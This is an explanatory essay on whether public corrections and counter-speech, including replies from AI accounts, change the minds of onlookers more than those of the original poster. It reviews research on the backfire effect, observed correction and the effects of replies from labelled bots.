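# AI Persuasion Aimed at Onlookers Rather Than the Person Being Argued With

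## Who a public argument is for, and why onlookers might respond differently

Most people who read an argument on social media never join in. Campaigners, researchers and platforms now use AI systems to answer false or hateful posts, usually hoping that the replies will influence these readers even if they don't persuade the person who posted. The idea that public replies can influence onlookers is much older than AI, and people often assert it without testing it.

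In an invented example, a man posts in a town's discussion group that the local hospital no longer treats patients over eighty. An account run by a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind current chatbots, replies that the hospital admitted 1,100 such patients last year and links to the figures. The man answers that hospital managers would publish numbers like that, and leaves his post up. Over the next few days, two thousand people scroll past without commenting.

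The man is the direct target of the reply, meaning the person whose claim it answers. The two thousand are onlookers, though many studies call them bystanders. For those who read it, the reply was a witnessed correction, meaning a correction of somebody else's false claim, which researchers also call "observed" or "observational" correction. If the man had insulted an ethnic group instead, the reply would have been counter-speech, a public reply that disputes or condemns a hateful post instead of removing it. If the account's operator had told it to keep arguing for one side of the hospital question against a person or another AI, the account would have been a debate agent.

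The hypothesis combines two claims, that the direct target of an argument does not change their mind and that onlookers do. Either could be true without the other. The first is not evidence for the second, though people sometimes treat it that way. If the reply was weak, it may have persuaded neither the target nor the onlookers.

Many people who write counter-speech already act on this hypothesis. Buerger (2024), in the literature review *Counterspeech*, reports that most of the counter-speakers interviewed for the Dangerous Speech Project write mainly for the hundreds or thousands of people who may be reading, rather than to change the person they answer. Some want to reach what Buerger calls the "movable middle", people with fairly moderate views. Others want to encourage people who already agree with them to speak up, which requires no change of mind. Buerger also thinks that changing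 the original author is harder than influencing the audience but not impossible, so the first claim should be "seldom moves", not "never moves".

### Mill's bystander and Schopenhauer's audience

John Stuart Mill states both halves of the hypothesis in *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues that rival opinions often each hold part of the truth, and that open conflict between them brings out the missing parts. Near the end he concedes that free discussion does not cure partisans and often makes them worse, since a truth they had overlooked is "rejected all the more violently because proclaimed by persons regarded as opponents". He thinks the good effect is on "the calmer and more disinterested bystander", where "disinterested" means having no stake in the outcome.

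Mill's claim depends on the bystander hearing both sides, a condition that modern retellings tend to drop. He says that errors harden into prejudice when people attend to only one side, and he thinks few people can judge a question well when only one side has an advocate in front of them. Somebody who sees the hospital post in a feed but never opens the replies doesn't meet this condition. Mill was also thinking of how a society's opinions improve over time, not how a reader will answer a questionnaire five minutes later.

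Mill also writes that abuse from the side that holds the prevailing opinion deters people from expressing the contrary view and from listening to those who do. He says that people with an unpopular opinion get a hearing only if they use scrupulously moderate language. If he is right, a harsh reply from the majority side can stop a thread's readers from voicing disagreement without convincing any of them.

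About thirty years earlier, the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer had drafted a much less hopeful account. His *Die Kunst, Recht zu behalten* ("The Art of Being Right"), a nearly finished manuscript from about 1830 found among his papers, lists 38 tricks for winning an argument whether or not one is right. The 28th, for scholars arguing in front of an uneducated audience, is to raise an objection that only an expert can see is wrong.

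In his example, your opponent says that when a certain mountain range formed, its granite was molten, at some 480 degrees Fahrenheit, and lay under the sea. You reply that the sea would have boiled away long before, at 212 degrees, and the audience laughs. Nobody will sit through the answer your opponent would have to give, which is that the boiling point depends on air pressure, and that the steam from a half-evaporated sea would have raised the pressure enough to stop the rest from boiling.

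Schopenhauer also accepted the first half of the hypothesis, that arguing hardens the opponent's position. Near the end of his list, he says that calmly showing a man he is wrong embitters him more than an insult would, because it wounds his vanity. Both he and Mill think the audience can shift, but Mill expects a listener who hears both sides to end up nearer the truth, while Schopenhauer expects the listener to side with whoever makes the shallower and funnier point. An LLM can write either kind of reply, so evidence that onlookers respond to AI replies would not by itself show whether the replies do any good.

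### How researchers measure a change of mind

Neither philosopher ran a test. A modern experimenter would recruit people and use random assignment, letting chance decide who sees the hospital thread with the reply or without it. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, such as age, politics and trust in hospitals, so any later difference between them comes from the reply. Comparing people who chose to open the replies with people who didn't would not work, because the two groups probably differed to begin with.

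Suppose the experimenter then asks how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that the hospital turns away patients over eighty. If the people who saw the reply answer 35 on average and the others answer 40, the effect is 5 scale points. Other studies use four-point or seven-point scales, so researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary. If the SD here is 25 points, the effect is 0.2 SD, sometimes written d = 0.2. But this conversion makes the same effect look larger in a group whose answers vary less. With an SD of 15, a 5-point effect becomes 0.33 SD.

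*Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) pooled 17 studies that compared people who were warned that a persuasive message was coming with people who got the same message without a warning. The warned people were less persuaded by 0.38 SD (95 percent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.48), or about 9.5 points on a scale with an SD of 25. The effect was in the same direction in 16 of the 17 studies.

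It also matters what the question was about. After reading the thread, one person might think the hospital claim is false, which is a change of belief. Another might still believe it but see the group's norms differently, concluding that most members don't believe it or that posting such things is frowned on. *Echoes of Norms* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard division of norms into descriptive ones (what is common) and injunctive ones (what is appropriate). A third reader might decide not to share the post, which is a change of behaviour. Buerger counts counter-speech as effective if it dissuades members of the audience from spreading vitriol or brings out more counter-speech, so a reply could meet that standard without changing anyone's beliefs.

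Even answers about belief can mislead, because people may change their answers before they hear any argument, and an experimenter could mistake that change for persuasion. Wood and Quinn also looked at 20 studies that questioned people after the warning but before the message. Those people had already moved towards the message by 0.37 SD, apparently to avoid looking gullible when it later persuaded them. In seven studies, experimenters told some participants that the message had been cancelled, and the shift almost disappeared (0.08 SD).

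### Why onlookers might move more easily

The most familiar explanation is that onlookers don't risk losing face. The man in the hospital thread has committed himself to a claim in front of his neighbours, and he would lose face by conceding. An onlooker can change her mind without anyone knowing. She may also never have thought about the question before, so she has less to defend.

If this is right, onlookers who have already liked or shared the post, or who feel strongly about the subject, should behave more like the man who wrote it. Research on warnings supports this indirectly. Six of the experiments that Wood and Quinn reviewed compared people who had a lot at stake in the topic with people who had little. In five of them, the warning produced more resistance among people with more at stake. In one, the effect was 1.32 SD for people with more at stake and 0.17 SD for people with less,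 though the groups had only 20 to 40 people. Wood and Quinn suggest that people with a stake are already inclined to think hard, and the warning directs that thinking towards counterarguments.

Another of their results bears more directly on face. People shifted towards an announced message in studies where they gave their views privately on a questionnaire (0.40 SD, 16 studies), but not in studies where they expected to discuss or defend their views with someone (−0.14 SD, with a confidence interval that includes zero). This fits the face explanation but is far from proving it, because the second figure comes from only two studies and all of the results concern warnings, not posts that people have written themselves.

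Onlookers with weak commitments are easy to persuade, so the next false post can sway them as easily as the correction did. But onlookers are not always uncommitted. In a thread about immigration or abortion, many silent readers will have views as fixed as the original poster's.

A second explanation is that onlookers don't feel targeted. *Voice Persuades* (2019) summarises the finding that people who notice an attempt to persuade them tend to ignore the message or argue against it, so the attempt can be self-defeating. A message meant for somebody else might not provoke this resistance.

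In 1962, Elaine Walster and Leon Festinger tested whether an argument persuades people more when they think the speakers don't know they are listening. They took Stanford students on a tour of a psychology laboratory and invited them to try "blind listening" from an observation room to graduate students talking next door. The conversation was a six-minute tape arguing that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. It cited invented studies and suggested that smoking might even be good for you because it releases tension. Half the groups believed that the speakers knew they were listening, and the other half believed that they didn't. A week later, a different experimenter visited a regular class and handed out what looked like a medical survey from the National Institutes of Health, which included four questions about smoking and cancer. The students who thought they had listened unnoticed had moved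 further towards the view on the tape.

The week's delay and the apparently unrelated survey were clever, because they gave students little reason to connect the questions with the tour. But any smoker in the room would have been glad to hear the message. Three years later, *Ineffectiveness of "overheard" counterpropaganda* (Brock and Becker, 1965) concluded that overheard messages were ineffective when they went against what the listener already thought. A correction goes against the views of anyone who believed the post, so overhearing may help most with readers who had no view or were already leaning towards the correction.

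The 1962 result may also not carry over well to social media. All the students in the experiment were listening in, but the effect was weaker when the speakers seemed to know it. Readers of a public thread are in a similar position to those students, because nobody who replies there can plausibly be unaware of an audience. Any remaining advantage is lost if the reply is plainly written for onlookers or comes from an account labelled as an automated corrector. The label works as a warning, and warnings reduced persuasion in nearly all of the 17 studies above. On this explanation, the best reply for onlookers is one that seems to be a sincere attempt to talk to the person it answers.

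The other two explanations concern what readers infer about other people from a reply. One is that a visible objection shows readers there are limits to what the community accepts. Wang and colleagues describe the readers of hateful threads as a "silent majority", often opposed to the hate, whose silence others may take for tolerance. This explanation predicts changes in perceived norms and in what people post, but little about private belief. It also predicts that the replier's standing matters. In earlier research that Wang and colleagues review, people were readier to follow interventions by high-status members of a community than those by outsiders with no established identity. A new AI account is such an outsider unless the platform or the group's moderators visibly support it.

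There is evidence that people copy the conduct they see in a thread. Buerger summarises a Facebook product test in which George Berry and Sean Taylor compared ordering comments by time with ordering them by engagement. Ranking by engagement made better comments more visible, and users who saw them then wrote better comments themselves. Berry and Taylor attribute this to users picking up how others behave. The test does not show that anyone changed their opinion of the subject under discussion.

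The last explanation is that a reply shows onlookers that not everybody agrees. Chaiken (1980) cites experiments in which people found a message less persuasive when they overheard an audience disapprove of it than when they overheard approval, and suggests that they were using a rule of thumb about consensus instead of weighing the arguments. A related idea is the spiral of silence, in which people who think they are in a minority keep quiet, making the minority look even smaller. One dissenting reply could interrupt this cycle.

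If consensus is what sways readers, a badly argued reply should persuade them nearly as well as a good one, and ten repliers should persuade them more than one. Readers should also discount a crowd of objectors once they learn that one operator runs them all. Until then, coordinated accounts can fake agreement, a problem known as manufactured consensus. If an AI in the argument visibly changes its position, readers might follow it for the same reason they follow a crowd.

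### Why a reply might do harm

Replying also has costs, and some of them fall on the same onlookers.

The first is repetition. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A reply that restates the hospital claim in order to deny it exposes readers to the claim again. Most of them will also read the denial, but someone skimming may remember only the claim. This would make a correction less effective without necessarily cancelling its benefit, so it is a weaker worry than the backfire effect, in which a correction leaves people more convinced of the false claim than they would otherwise have been. If repetition is the problem, replies that lead with the true figure should do better than replies that quote the post.

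Arguing with a post can also bring it a larger audience, because many platforms show a post to more people when it attracts comments, including objections. Buerger describes how members of #jagärhar, a large Swedish group that answers hateful comments together, plan their work to take advantage of Facebook's algorithms. A ranking system that promotes their comments can also promote the thread they are objecting to. A person with a free evening can affect only a handful of threads, but an automated account can answer every post that matches a search, including the many that would otherwise have gone unread. The size of the effect depends on ranking rules that platforms change often and rarely publish in full, so an estimate from one site or year may not hold for another.

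Finally, readers may come to dislike the replier. A pedantic or preachy correction can make the person being corrected look like the victim, and an account that replies too often is annoying whatever it says. The effect of this dislike is harder to predict. Wang and colleagues report that a counter-speech bot that performed badly discouraged some onlookers from joining in but provoked others to do the job themselves. If a bot performs well, people may leave the arguing to it.

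### Adding up the effects

Most of these considerations fit into one line of arithmetic:

Net effect = N × a × b + t − M × h

Everything is in points on the 100-point belief scale, with positive numbers meaning movement towards the truth.

- N is the number of people who see the thread whether or not anyone replies.
- a is the share of them who read the reply.
- b is the average shift among those readers.
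- t is the direct target's shift.
- M is the number of extra viewers the reply attracts to the thread.
- h is the average harm to each of those extra viewers from meeting the false claim, after allowing for any good the reply does them.

In an invented example, the hospital thread has 2,000 viewers, and a tenth of them read the reply and move an average of half a point towards the truth. The man who posted the thread gets annoyed and moves 5 points the wrong way. The reply also brings in 300 extra viewers, each of whom ends up 0.4 points worse off. The total is 100 − 5 − 120 = −25, so the reply does slightly more harm than good, mainly because of the extra viewers it attracted.

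Changing one number at a time shows which ones matter:

| Change | Net effect |
|---|---|
| None | −25 |
| Target does not react at all (t = 0) | −20 |
| Target reacts twice as badly (t = −10) | −30 |
| Reply attracts 150 extra viewers, not 300 | +35 |
| Readers move 0.7 points, not 0.5 | +15 |
| Readers move 0.5 points the wrong way | −225 |

The man's annoyance barely affects the total. The total changes sign if the reply attracts fewer than about 238 extra viewers, or if the average reader moves a little more than 0.6 points. But if the man changed his mind completely and moved 60 points towards the truth, the total would be +40, so a real conversion would matter in a thread this small. In a thread ten times the size, with everything else in proportion, the same conversion would still leave the total at −140.

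The explanations above are mostly about what changes b. Low commitment and the sense of overhearing raise it. Repetition and irritation lower it, possibly below zero, as would a reply of the kind Schopenhauer recommends if the person using it is wrong. Mill's condition that the bystander hear both sides roughly corresponds to a, the share who read the reply. The sum leaves out norms because it measures belief. Someone who cares mainly about whether readers copy an abusive post would need to redo it in a different unit, and might get a different answer.

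The formula is crude in other ways. It gives every viewer equal weight and ignores how long a shift lasts. An average shift of half a point could mean that everyone moved slightly or that one reader in a hundred moved 50 points. The formula also leaves out what the author does next. If the reply provokes him into posting five more times, it does more harm than t measures.

A b as small as the one in the example would also be very hard to detect. With an SD of 25, half a point is 0.02 SD. An experimenter would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small at the usual significance threshold. For an effect of 0.2 SD, about 400 in each group would be enough. An experiment with a few hundred participants can show that b is not large, but it can easily miss a b, positive or negative, that would determine the sum for a popular thread.

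## Whether corrections make people believe false claims more

Many people who see no point in trying to persuade the direct target have the backfire effect in mind. If a reply only makes the man in the hospital thread surer of his claim, there is no point in writing it for him. But some of the onlookers who read the reply believe the claim too, and if corrections make believers surer in general, this one will make those onlookers surer as well. So anyone who wants to reply for the onlookers' sake should hope that backfire is rare, even though it seems to support giving up on the direct target.

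In nearly all the research on backfire, people read a correction on their own as part of a study, so they were neither direct targets nor onlookers. Participants who already believed the claim come closest to direct targets, and those who had never heard it resemble onlookers who first learn of the claim from the reply.

### Corrections that clash with a reader's politics

Researchers have proposed two ways a correction could backfire. In a worldview backfire, the correction threatens a belief the reader is attached to, and the reader defends that belief by holding it more strongly. In a familiarity backfire, the correction repeats the false claim, and the reader later finds the claim familiar but has forgotten that it was false.

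The worldview version became famous through an experiment in *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). Participants read mock news articles containing a misleading claim from a politician, in some versions followed by a correction. The best-known article used a genuine quotation from President George W. Bush implying that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. The correction cited the Duelfer Report, the findings of the official search for the weapons, which indicated that he had neither stockpiles nor an active programme. Participants then said how far they agreed that Iraq had had both. Among conservatives, 64 percent of those who read the correction agreed, compared with 32 percent of those who did not.

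That was in 2005. When Nyhan and Reifler collected new data in 2006, the backfire did not appear again, as Swire, Berinsky and colleagues (2017) note in *Processing political misinformation*. The first result spread much more widely than the second. *Nudges in a post-truth world* (2017) describes the Iraq experiment and adds that the effect "has been documented many times".

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then ran a much larger test, published in 2019. They corrected 52 claims in experiments with about 10,100 people, choosing political issues on which a worldview backfire seemed most likely. They found no backfire on any issue.

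In November 2015, Swire and colleagues showed 1,776 Americans four false and four true statements that Donald Trump had made while campaigning. Republicans who supported Trump believed the statements more when they were attributed to him. Their belief in the false ones still fell after a correction, though they were no less inclined to vote for him.

In *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* (2021), Nyhan argues that later research and media coverage exaggerated how general his original result was. He describes an emerging consensus that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate.

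### Corrections that introduce a false claim

The familiarity version matters more for onlookers. Many of the two thousand people scrolling past the hospital thread have no political stake in the claim that the hospital turns people away and had never heard it before, so the reply itself could give them the idea.

For years, the main evidence that corrections make people believe false claims more was an unpublished study, described in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020). People read a flyer that set myths about the flu vaccine beside facts. Half an hour later, they misremembered many of the myths as facts, and they liked the vaccine less than people who had not seen the flyer. Another team later tested several ways of correcting flu-vaccine myths, including that flyer, and found that the myths-and-facts format worked best.

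Ecker and colleagues designed their study to make a familiarity backfire as likely as possible. They picked claims that hardly anyone had heard before and presented them as mock social-media posts. Each correction came from an invented fact-checking account and only repeated the claim with the word "FALSE" and a red cross. Most participants answered questions a week later, when people tend to have forgotten the details of a correction but still find the claim familiar. For the main, indirect measure, participants rated statements that did not repeat the claim but would be plausible if it were true. The researchers used these ratings to calculate a score from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning reasoning more in line with the false claims.

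| What participants had seen | Experiment 1, after a week | Experiment 2, at once | Experiment 2, after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (tested once) | 5.06 | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| False claim only | 5.31 | 5.22 | 5.51 |
| Correction only | 5.40 | 3.65 | 4.99 |
| False claim, then correction | 5.04 | 3.49 | 4.98 |

In the first experiment, with 371 people, the correction on its own backfired slightly. Indirect belief scores were 5.40 with the correction and 5.06 without it, a statistically significant difference, but the same people's direct ratings of the claims barely differed (4.38 and 4.39). The second experiment, with 939 people, found no backfire. In the third, 408 people also had to memorise patterns of dots while reading the corrections. A week later, the correction still helped those given easy patterns (4.74, against 5.11 for people who had seen nothing) but made no difference for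 those given hard ones (5.08). Across the three experiments, the indirect scores were about nine times more likely if there was no backfire effect than if there was one.

In the second experiment, the large immediate benefit for people who saw only the correction disappeared within a week, leaving them where they would have been if they had never come across the subject. People who saw only the false claim ended up half a point worse off, or 5 points on the 100-point scale used earlier. The invented example assumed a harm of only 0.4 points for each extra viewer the reply attracts. If the real harm is close to 5 points for viewers who see the post but skip the reply, attracting an audience to a thread is a much bigger danger than repeating the claim in the reply. However, the half-point figure comes from obscure claims that participants had no way to judge, and the equivalent difference in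 the first experiment was smaller and not statistically significant.

A "FALSE" label also tells readers that somebody has made the claim. A denial without that context might be worse. In 2021, Autry and Duarte reported that readers who were told that a car in a story "was not blue", when nobody had suggested it was, became more likely to think of it as blue. They found this effect with one story, but it was not statistically significant with a wider set. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) tested denials of something more important, the cause of an event. In one of their news reports, a football club has dropped its star player from an important match. Some participants read early on that he had failed a drug test, and some later read a statement that his absence was not due to a failed drug test. The crucial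 participants read the denial without having seen the accusation.

In an experiment where 276 people answered open questions about the reports, those who had read only a denial were not significantly more likely to mention the false cause than those who had read neither the claim nor the denial. A second experiment, with 604 people, used rating scales and added a one-week delay. Immediately after reading, the denial alone reduced reliance on the false cause by 0.48 SD. A week later the effect was 0.04 SD, indistinguishable from zero.

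Prike and colleagues found one possible exception. Their third experiment, with another 276 people, used some denials that readers had reason to distrust, such as a city spokesperson insisting that the cost of a stadium had not caused a budget deficit. These denials led people to mention the false cause more often in open-ended answers. One participant reasoned that officials had denied it, "so it is probably due to the sports arena". The rating scales showed no backfire among the same people. The open-ended measure may also exaggerate the problem, since people who have read neither the claim nor the denial almost never mention the false cause, so their scores can only go up.

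I would still take this result seriously for public replies, because even rational readers could react this way. A denial from an interested party is sometimes a clue that the claim is true. If the account in the hospital thread belongs to the hospital, onlookers may wonder why it is so keen to answer. Unlike the spokesperson's bare denial, though, the linked figures give them something to check.

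The best published evidence for a familiarity backfire concerned vaccines. In 2017, Pluviano and colleagues reported that people who read a sheet of vaccine myths and facts were more likely, a week later, to believe that vaccines cause side effects and are linked to autism. The study had 120 participants, and a follow-up with 60 parents gave similar results. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023), Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson repeated the 2017 study with 380 people in Britain and added a condition that listed only the myths, labelled as myths.

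None of the materials increased false beliefs, immediately or after a week, including among parents and the participants most worried about vaccines. The sheet of myths and facts reduced concern about side effects and belief in the autism link when people answered immediately. With about 75 people in each group, the study could rule out a backfire as large as the original one, but could have missed a small one.

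### How unreliable questions create false backfires

If backfire is hard to reproduce, something else must have caused at least some of the earlier findings. One possible cause is that people don't answer survey questions consistently.

Suppose everyone in a group truly rates the hospital claim at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, but on any day each person is equally likely to answer 3, 5 or 7. If a researcher asks them twice, there are nine equally likely pairs of answers. In three of them (3 then 5, 3 then 7, and 5 then 7), the second answer is at least two points higher. About a third of the group will seem to have become more convinced, although nothing has changed their minds.

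If everyone reads a correction between the two questions, and it lowers their true rating from 5 to 4, their second answer will be 2, 4 or 6. One pair of answers in nine, 3 then 6, still shows a rise of at least two points. A researcher who looked only at people who read the correction would conclude that it had backfired on 11 percent of them, even though it had moved everyone towards the truth. The result would look even worse among people who first answered 3, because their average rises from 3 to 4. If people always answered with their true rating, the correction would not appear to backfire on anyone.

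The remedy is a test-retest control, a second group that answers the same questions twice without seeing any corrections. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) used one in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*. In two experiments, with 388 and 532 people, participants rated 21 false claims and rated them again three weeks later. The claims ranged from the causes of the gender pay gap to whether Marmite is mostly meat. In the first experiment, an average of 12.65 percent of people who had read a correction raised their rating by two points or more, compared with 24.03 percent of the control group. The second experiment showed the same pattern. Corrected people were not significantly more likely than controls to raise their rating of any single claim by that much in either experiment.

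The backfire rate ranged from about 3 percent to about 34 percent of corrected people, depending on the claim. Swire-Thompson and colleagues measured each claim's reliability by how closely the control group's first answers matched their second ones. Corrections seemed to backfire more on less reliable claims, with correlations of −.61 in the first experiment and −.73 in the second (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). They did not backfire more on claims that participants considered important or had believed strongly. The result for strongly believed claims is some evidence against the worldview explanation.

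Unfamiliar claims showed more apparent backfire, but people also answered questions about them least consistently. With only 21 claims, the experiments can't clearly separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of inconsistent answers. People who have just heard of something may have no settled opinion about it, so the inconsistency may come from their beliefs as much as from the questions.

Two other findings fit this account. In an earlier review by Swire-Thompson and others, single-question measures made up half of all measures but produced 81 percent of the reported backfires. In the British vaccine study, 20 percent of the control group showed more vaccine misperceptions immediately after reading fact sheets unrelated to vaccine safety, compared with only 5 percent of people who had read the myths and facts.

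Chance findings are more likely when researchers examine many small groups. Swire-Thompson and colleagues know of worldview backfires only in subgroups, and not consistently in the same ones. If a correction has no effect and a researcher checks 20 separate subgroups at the usual 5 percent threshold, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will show a significant backfire. This is a good reason to give the Iraq result less weight than the larger studies that followed, though it doesn't prove that the result was a fluke.

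Swire-Thompson and colleagues advise fact-checkers never to withhold a correction for fear of backfire. "Never" seems too strong given what Prike and colleagues found about distrusted sources, and there are other reasons to leave a post alone.

### The dispute over the average effect

Corrections could be harmless and still do little good. Chan and Albarracín (2023) seemed to show this in *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, which pooled 205 effect sizes from 74 research reports with 60,861 participants. The average effect was 0.19 SD, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.43, and they concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were "on average, not successful".

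The argument since then has been about what that average measures. Suppose people rate the hospital claim at 40 out of 100 before they see the post, 60 after seeing it, and 50 after reading the correction. The correction lowered their rating by 10 points, but the rating is still 10 points higher than it was at the start, which researchers call misinformation persistence. Chan and Albarracín counted the drop as positive and the remaining increase as negative, then pooled them. In this example the result is zero, even though the correction reversed half of the post's effect.

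In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) attribute the null result to this pooling of two different kinds of effect. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, makes the same objection using the example of a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost would wrongly suggest that the diet had failed.

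Chan and Albarracín (2025) defended their method in a reply in the December 2025 issue of *Nature Human Behaviour*. They say they never claimed corrections have no effect, and that by "debunking" they meant removing a false belief, not just weakening it. Their main aim was to learn what makes corrections work better or worse. Only 28 percent of the experiments reported both kinds of effect, so combining the two kinds let the analysis use more of the evidence.

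Butler and colleagues also point to publication bias. Researchers who study corrections seem to leave unsuccessful ones unpublished, while those who study how false beliefs persist seem to leave out cases where little of the belief survived. Chan and Albarracín argue that pooling largely balances these biases. The two sides also disagree about whether the paper has misled anyone. Butler and colleagues counted 18 papers, out of 52 that cited it, that took it to mean corrections are ineffective, while Chan and Albarracín counted six.

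The reply gives the correction effect separately as 0.39 SD, with a confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50. This number is more useful for somebody deciding whether to answer the hospital post, because it compares people who saw the false claim and a correction with people who saw only the claim. On a scale with an SD of 25, that is nearly 10 points. I think Butler and colleagues are right on this point. The pooled measure is particularly misleading about backfire, because the reply treats a negative score as a sign of it. If the correction had brought people down from 60 to 55, the two numbers would be +5 and −15, and the pooled score would be negative even though the correction had moved people towards the truth.

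Chan and Albarracín are right that the remaining false belief matters, and if unsuccessful corrections do go unpublished, the true effect is probably below 0.39 SD. The participants had also been recruited to read the correction, unlike people scrolling past a thread. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the main results from the original data and code, so the disagreement is not mainly about arithmetic, although they found discrepancies in some further checks. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that debunking generally reduces false beliefs without eliminating them, and works best when it explains in detail why the claim is wrong.

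### Belief and behaviour

Direct targets are therefore probably easier to persuade than the hypothesis assumes. People who believe a false claim usually believe it somewhat less after reading a correction, even when the claim suits their politics. The man in the hospital thread is harder to persuade because he could lose face, whereas the participants in these studies answered in private. That is a reason to expect a smaller shift from him, but it gives no particular reason to expect a correction to strengthen his belief.

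If he is 90 percent sure before the reply and 90 percent sure afterwards, the reply has failed to persuade him, but it has not backfired. Onlookers can easily confuse the two. When he answers that hospital managers would publish numbers like that, he seems to be growing more convinced, but he may have thought so all along, and nobody in the thread knows how sure he was before. I suspect much of the everyday confidence in the backfire effect comes from watching people argue back.

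A correction can affect the man's behaviour differently from his beliefs. Trump's supporters accepted corrections and still preferred Trump, and the sheet of vaccine myths and facts changed some beliefs without making people less hesitant to vaccinate. Behaviour can also get worse while belief stays the same or improves, as it did among some Twitter users after a public correction. The man's private belief might drop from 90 to 80, but he might then post five abusive comments about the hospital's staff out of embarrassment. A survey of his beliefs would record the correction as a success, even though onlookers would see the abusive comments.

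## Experiments on people who see someone else corrected

In other experiments, participants, like the people scrolling past the hospital thread, see one stranger post a false claim and another correct it. They then answer questions about what they believe. These experiments provide the most direct evidence on whether a public reply changes onlookers' beliefs, and in most of them the corrector is human.

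Researchers usually invent the person who posts the false claim, so these experiments measure only how the correction affects onlookers. They can't show whether onlookers are easier to persuade than the person being corrected, because there is no real person to question.

### How the experiments work

Leticia Bode and Emily Vraga, two American communication researchers, did much of this work. One of their early experiments, in spring 2016, concerned the Zika virus, which was spreading through the Americas and had been linked to birth defects. It had five steps:

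1. Students at a large American university filled in a short questionnaire and then read a mock Facebook feed. The instructions told them to take their time, and the button for the next page took at least five seconds to appear.
2. For some students, the feed included a post sharing a fake news story that blamed the outbreak on genetically modified mosquitoes.
3. Under the post, one group saw comments from two users who said the story was false and linked to the fact-checking site Snopes and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Another group saw the same two links as "related stories" picked by Facebook's algorithm.
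4. A control group saw a feed with neither the false post nor the corrections.
5. All the students rated three statements about the cause of the outbreak on a seven-point scale.

Belief in the mosquito story averaged 4.07 in the control group, 3.62 among students who saw the two users' comments, and 3.60 among those who saw the related stories. On the 100-point scale used earlier, the comments lowered belief by 7.5 points. But the analysis covered only 136 students, and a rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1 to 14 points.

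The control group never saw the mosquito story, so the result means that seeing the story and its correction left students better informed than seeing neither. In other experiments, the control group sees a false post without the reply, which is the more useful comparison for someone deciding whether to reply.

In the earlier sum, that comparison corresponds to b, the shift among people who read the reply. The Zika comparison is closer to h, the harm to each extra viewer, if those viewers also read the reply. If the Zika result holds more generally, those viewers end up better informed, so h is negative.

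### Experts, ordinary users and bots

Corrections from ordinary users have had mixed results. When Vraga and Bode tested corrections of the Zika claim on Facebook and Twitter, a user's correction worked only if it cited a source.

Vraga and Bode (2018), in *Using Expert Sources to Correct Health Misinformation in Social Media*, compared one correction with two, and corrections from an ordinary user with corrections from the CDC. Participants (1,384, according to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations) saw a false Zika story on a mock Twitter feed. All the corrections contained the same information. A single correction from another user did not reduce false beliefs, but one from the CDC did, and issuing it did not reduce the CDC's credibility. Corrections worked better on people who were more misinformed to begin with, though those people also had more false beliefs to correct.

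A later experiment found no such advantage for an expert body. In *Addressing COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media Preemptively and Responsively*, Vraga and Bode (2021) showed 1,596 Americans a mock Facebook feed in May 2020. In some versions, a user claimed that hot baths protect against coronavirus, and either another user or a "WHO info bot" replied with a graphic from the World Health Organization (WHO). Other participants saw the graphic as a separate post, without the false claim.

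The graphic made people less likely to believe that a hot bath raises body temperature, whoever posted it. Vraga and Bode suspect that the source made no difference because the graphic itself carried the WHO's name. The graphic did not immediately change beliefs about whether hot baths prevent COVID-19, but more than half of the control group already thought that claim was at least probably false.

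About a week later, 1,122 participants answered the questions again. In three of the four groups that had seen the graphic, belief in the body-temperature claim was still lower than in the control group. The effect seems to have lasted longer than in Ecker and colleagues' research, where corrections of obscure claims wore off within a week. However, the debriefing at the end of the first session had shown the graphic to everyone, including the controls. The later comparison is therefore between people who saw the graphic twice and people who saw it once, so it doesn't cleanly test how long one correction lasts.

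In *Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation and Corrections*, Tang, Burston and colleagues (2025) compared corrections from a user with corrections from an openly labelled bot. Their 1,576 participants were American parents whose children were not fully vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cancer. In a mock Reddit thread, someone claimed that the vaccine increases the risk of autoimmune diseases. The correction was the same whether a user or an account called "AI_checker" posted it.

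On a five-point scale, where higher numbers mean more accurate beliefs, parents who saw the bot's correction averaged 3.53. Those who saw the user's correction averaged 3.34, and controls who saw no thread averaged 3.26. Only the difference between the bot and control groups was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that bots persuade better than users. Only about half of the parents could remember what kind of account had made the correction.

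In longer versions of the thread, another user then made a second false claim, that children who aren't having sex don't need the vaccine. Replying to this claim had no measurable effect on the accuracy of parents' beliefs about it, which was 3.60 when nobody replied, 3.58 when the bot wrote a tailored reply, and 3.61 when a user replied.

Tang and colleagues conclude that beliefs became relatively fixed once a second false claim appeared, which may be too strong for the first claim. Parents who saw the longer threads scored between 3.42 and 3.50 on that claim, closer to the 3.53 in the bot's short thread than to the controls' 3.26. The first correction may have kept some of its effect, but the experiment was too small to confirm this.

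### The argument for correcting in public

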